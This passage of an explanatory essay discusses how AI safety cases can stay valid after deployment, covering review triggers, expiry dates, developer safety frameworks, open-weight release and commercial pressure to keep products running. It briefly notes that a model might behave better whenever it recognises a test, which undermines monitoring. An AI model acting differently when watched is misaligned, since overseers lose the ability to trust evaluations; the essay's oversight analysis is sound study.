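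A lower trigger detects a change sooner but causes more false alarms. If the trigger is more than 16 hostile emails in a month, the usual rate of 100 a year would cause a false alarm only about once in 15 years. If the rate doubled, about half of all months would exceed 16, so the company would need two months on average to notice.

Many companies can't fully control the version of their system. As Lee and colleagues point out, they build on a supplier's models, which the supplier may update without notice. A company could ask its supplier for a fixed version. Otherwise it would have to run its own tests often enough to detect unannounced changes.

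The company also needs to decide what happens if nobody has reviewed the claim by January 3, 2028. If the assistant keeps running by default, a busy manager can extend the claim by doing nothing. If a program instead turns off outside email on that date, somebody has to justify turning it back on.

### What developers say about review

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, using information at most 30 days old. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed publicly. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

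By the time a new report appears, the information in the previous one could therefore be seven months old. In the example with a doubling time of two months, the risk would have grown elevenfold. Anthropic also promises continual red-teaming and bug bounties, so it doesn't rely on the reports alone. But the 30 days for internal models start only when Anthropic has made its determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making it after a model is first used.

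In the policy, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommended standard against misuse for weapons, but declines to give "guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, is similarly cautious about AI systems that act against their developer's wishes. It rates the risk from this model as very low, but higher than for earlier models because its capabilities had grown, even though it appeared to be the best aligned model so far. It adds that the assessment doesn't automatically carry over to later models, and that the company has to improve its protections faster as capabilities grow, which assumes that conditions will become harder rather than calmer.

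OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties reviews mainly to events. It requires a new review for every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, for updates that make a model unexpectedly more capable, and for significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. OpenAI also reviews its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. Events can trigger a review sooner than a fixed schedule would, but only if somebody notices them, and slow changes such as a growing number of attackers may never trigger one.

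OpenAI has since added a document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. When the company accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons "may no longer hold". This is close to what DeepMind's reviewers recommend, but outsiders can use these conditions only if OpenAI publishes them. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI also reconsiders at least every six months whether to update its model reports under EU rules.

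The reviewers found in the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google DeepMind leaves a safety margin by setting alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers critical. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test will stay below the critical level. Whether this works depends on how fast capabilities grow between tests. DeepMind has since published a newer version of its framework, but the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

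So all three companies plan for change after deployment. But a review date is a weaker commitment than an expiry date, because a product normally stays in use when its review is late.

### Models that nobody can recall

A developer who has released a model's weights can't change or recall downloaded copies. This makes the response time in the timing rule infinite, so no margin is large enough if the risk keeps growing.

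A safety claim for released weights therefore has to hold from the day of release for as long as people use the model, even as tools and attack methods improve. The developer could argue that the model lacks dangerous knowledge and that nobody can easily add it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) try to make this argument possible by filtering the data the model first learns from, which is harder to undo than a refusal added at the end of training. They also write that there is not yet a robust science of managing the risks of open-weight models.

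A developer could argue instead that society will cope with misuse, for example because the model also helps defenders repair software. Clymer and colleagues leave this argument out of their safety case but explain how it would fit their uplift model, in which better defences reduce either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage it does. This claim depends on other people improving their defences, and the developer can't withdraw the model if they don't.

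Permanence is also part of the appeal of open weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that they are the only way an AI can truly be its user's property, because a company can't later restrict or remove it. The essay also acknowledges that nobody can then keep the model from criminals. Before releasing the weights, a developer could offer the model through its own servers for several months, while it can still withdraw the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new review. A good record on the company's servers would still be weak evidence about users who remove the safeguards.

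### Pressure to keep a product running

Even when a model runs on the company's own servers, someone has to be willing to withdraw it. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes the premise that the developer will keep the safeguards in place, supported mainly by the developer's own stated policy. Withdrawal immediately costs revenue and disrupts customers, while its benefit is avoiding a disaster that might never have happened.

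Competition adds to the pressure. If a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The current version recommends standards for the whole industry but doesn't commit Anthropic to meeting them alone. The company argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will determine how fast AI develops. That may be a good argument about the world's total risk, but it means a competitor's actions can loosen the limits on a safety claim, and the claim should include that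 condition.

Companies do sometimes hold back, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small set of outside customers. But withholding a new model is easier than taking away one that customers already use. Developers can make withdrawal more likely by preparing smaller steps than a complete shutdown, such as removing one tool or limiting access to verified customers. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before launch. DeepMind's reviewers add that someone needs clear authority to veto a deployment, because otherwise commercial pressure can override the judgement of safety staff.

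Monitoring can weaken as models change. For instance, a newer model might behave better whenever it recognises a test. Developers therefore need to keep testing their monitors too.

### The cost of keeping a safety case current

Frequent reviews take a lot of work. The external review of DeepMind's safety case took six people about one day a week for three months, or four person-months, for a single round with little input from the company. If a safety case were meant to hold for four months, a three-month review that began on the first day would leave only one month before the case expired.

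Rushing can also make evaluations worse. Anthropic's original policy required them every three months. According to a company change log (Anthropic, 2026), one set finished three days late because teams were improving their methods, and in October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality evaluations.

Continual updates also make a safety case harder to audit. An auditor who spends a month on one version may find that the developer has replaced it twice. A series of small edits can weaken the argument even if each looks harmless. If software updates the numbers automatically, the case may look current although nobody has reconsidered its reasoning.

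Lee and colleagues propose a system that would address some of these problems. One tool would add new test and monitoring results to a numbered version of the safety case. Regulators or accredited auditors would use another to check that version for completeness and consistency. A shared registry would store the approved versions so that auditors could trace changes. The system would save clerical work and stop developers from quietly replacing an argument, but it wouldn't show whether the argument was right.

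Much of a safety case also stays the same from month to month. The email company doesn't have to rewrite its argument when its monthly count of hostile emails changes, as long as the count stays within the stated limits. A full review is necessary only when the claim expires or one of the triggers occurs. OpenAI likewise expects most deployments to need few safeguards beyond those it has already tested.

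A developer that can't review its system often can keep a larger safety margin. Under the timing rule, halving the risk adds one doubling time to the period before the next correction has to take effect. With a doubling time of two months and a one-month response, a company that wants to test only once a year must start at about one ninetieth of the threshold. It might reduce the risk that far by giving the system fewer permissions or fewer users. Clymer and colleagues warn against too much caution, because evaluations that keep raising false alarms burden companies unnecessarily.

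The objection is strongest for fast-changing systems that could do severe harm, because their safety cases need both frequent and careful review. If a review takes three months and its conclusion stays valid for only two, hiring more auditors may not help, because some of the work can't be done in parallel. The developer then has to slow the changes, reduce what the system can do, or operate it without a valid safety case.
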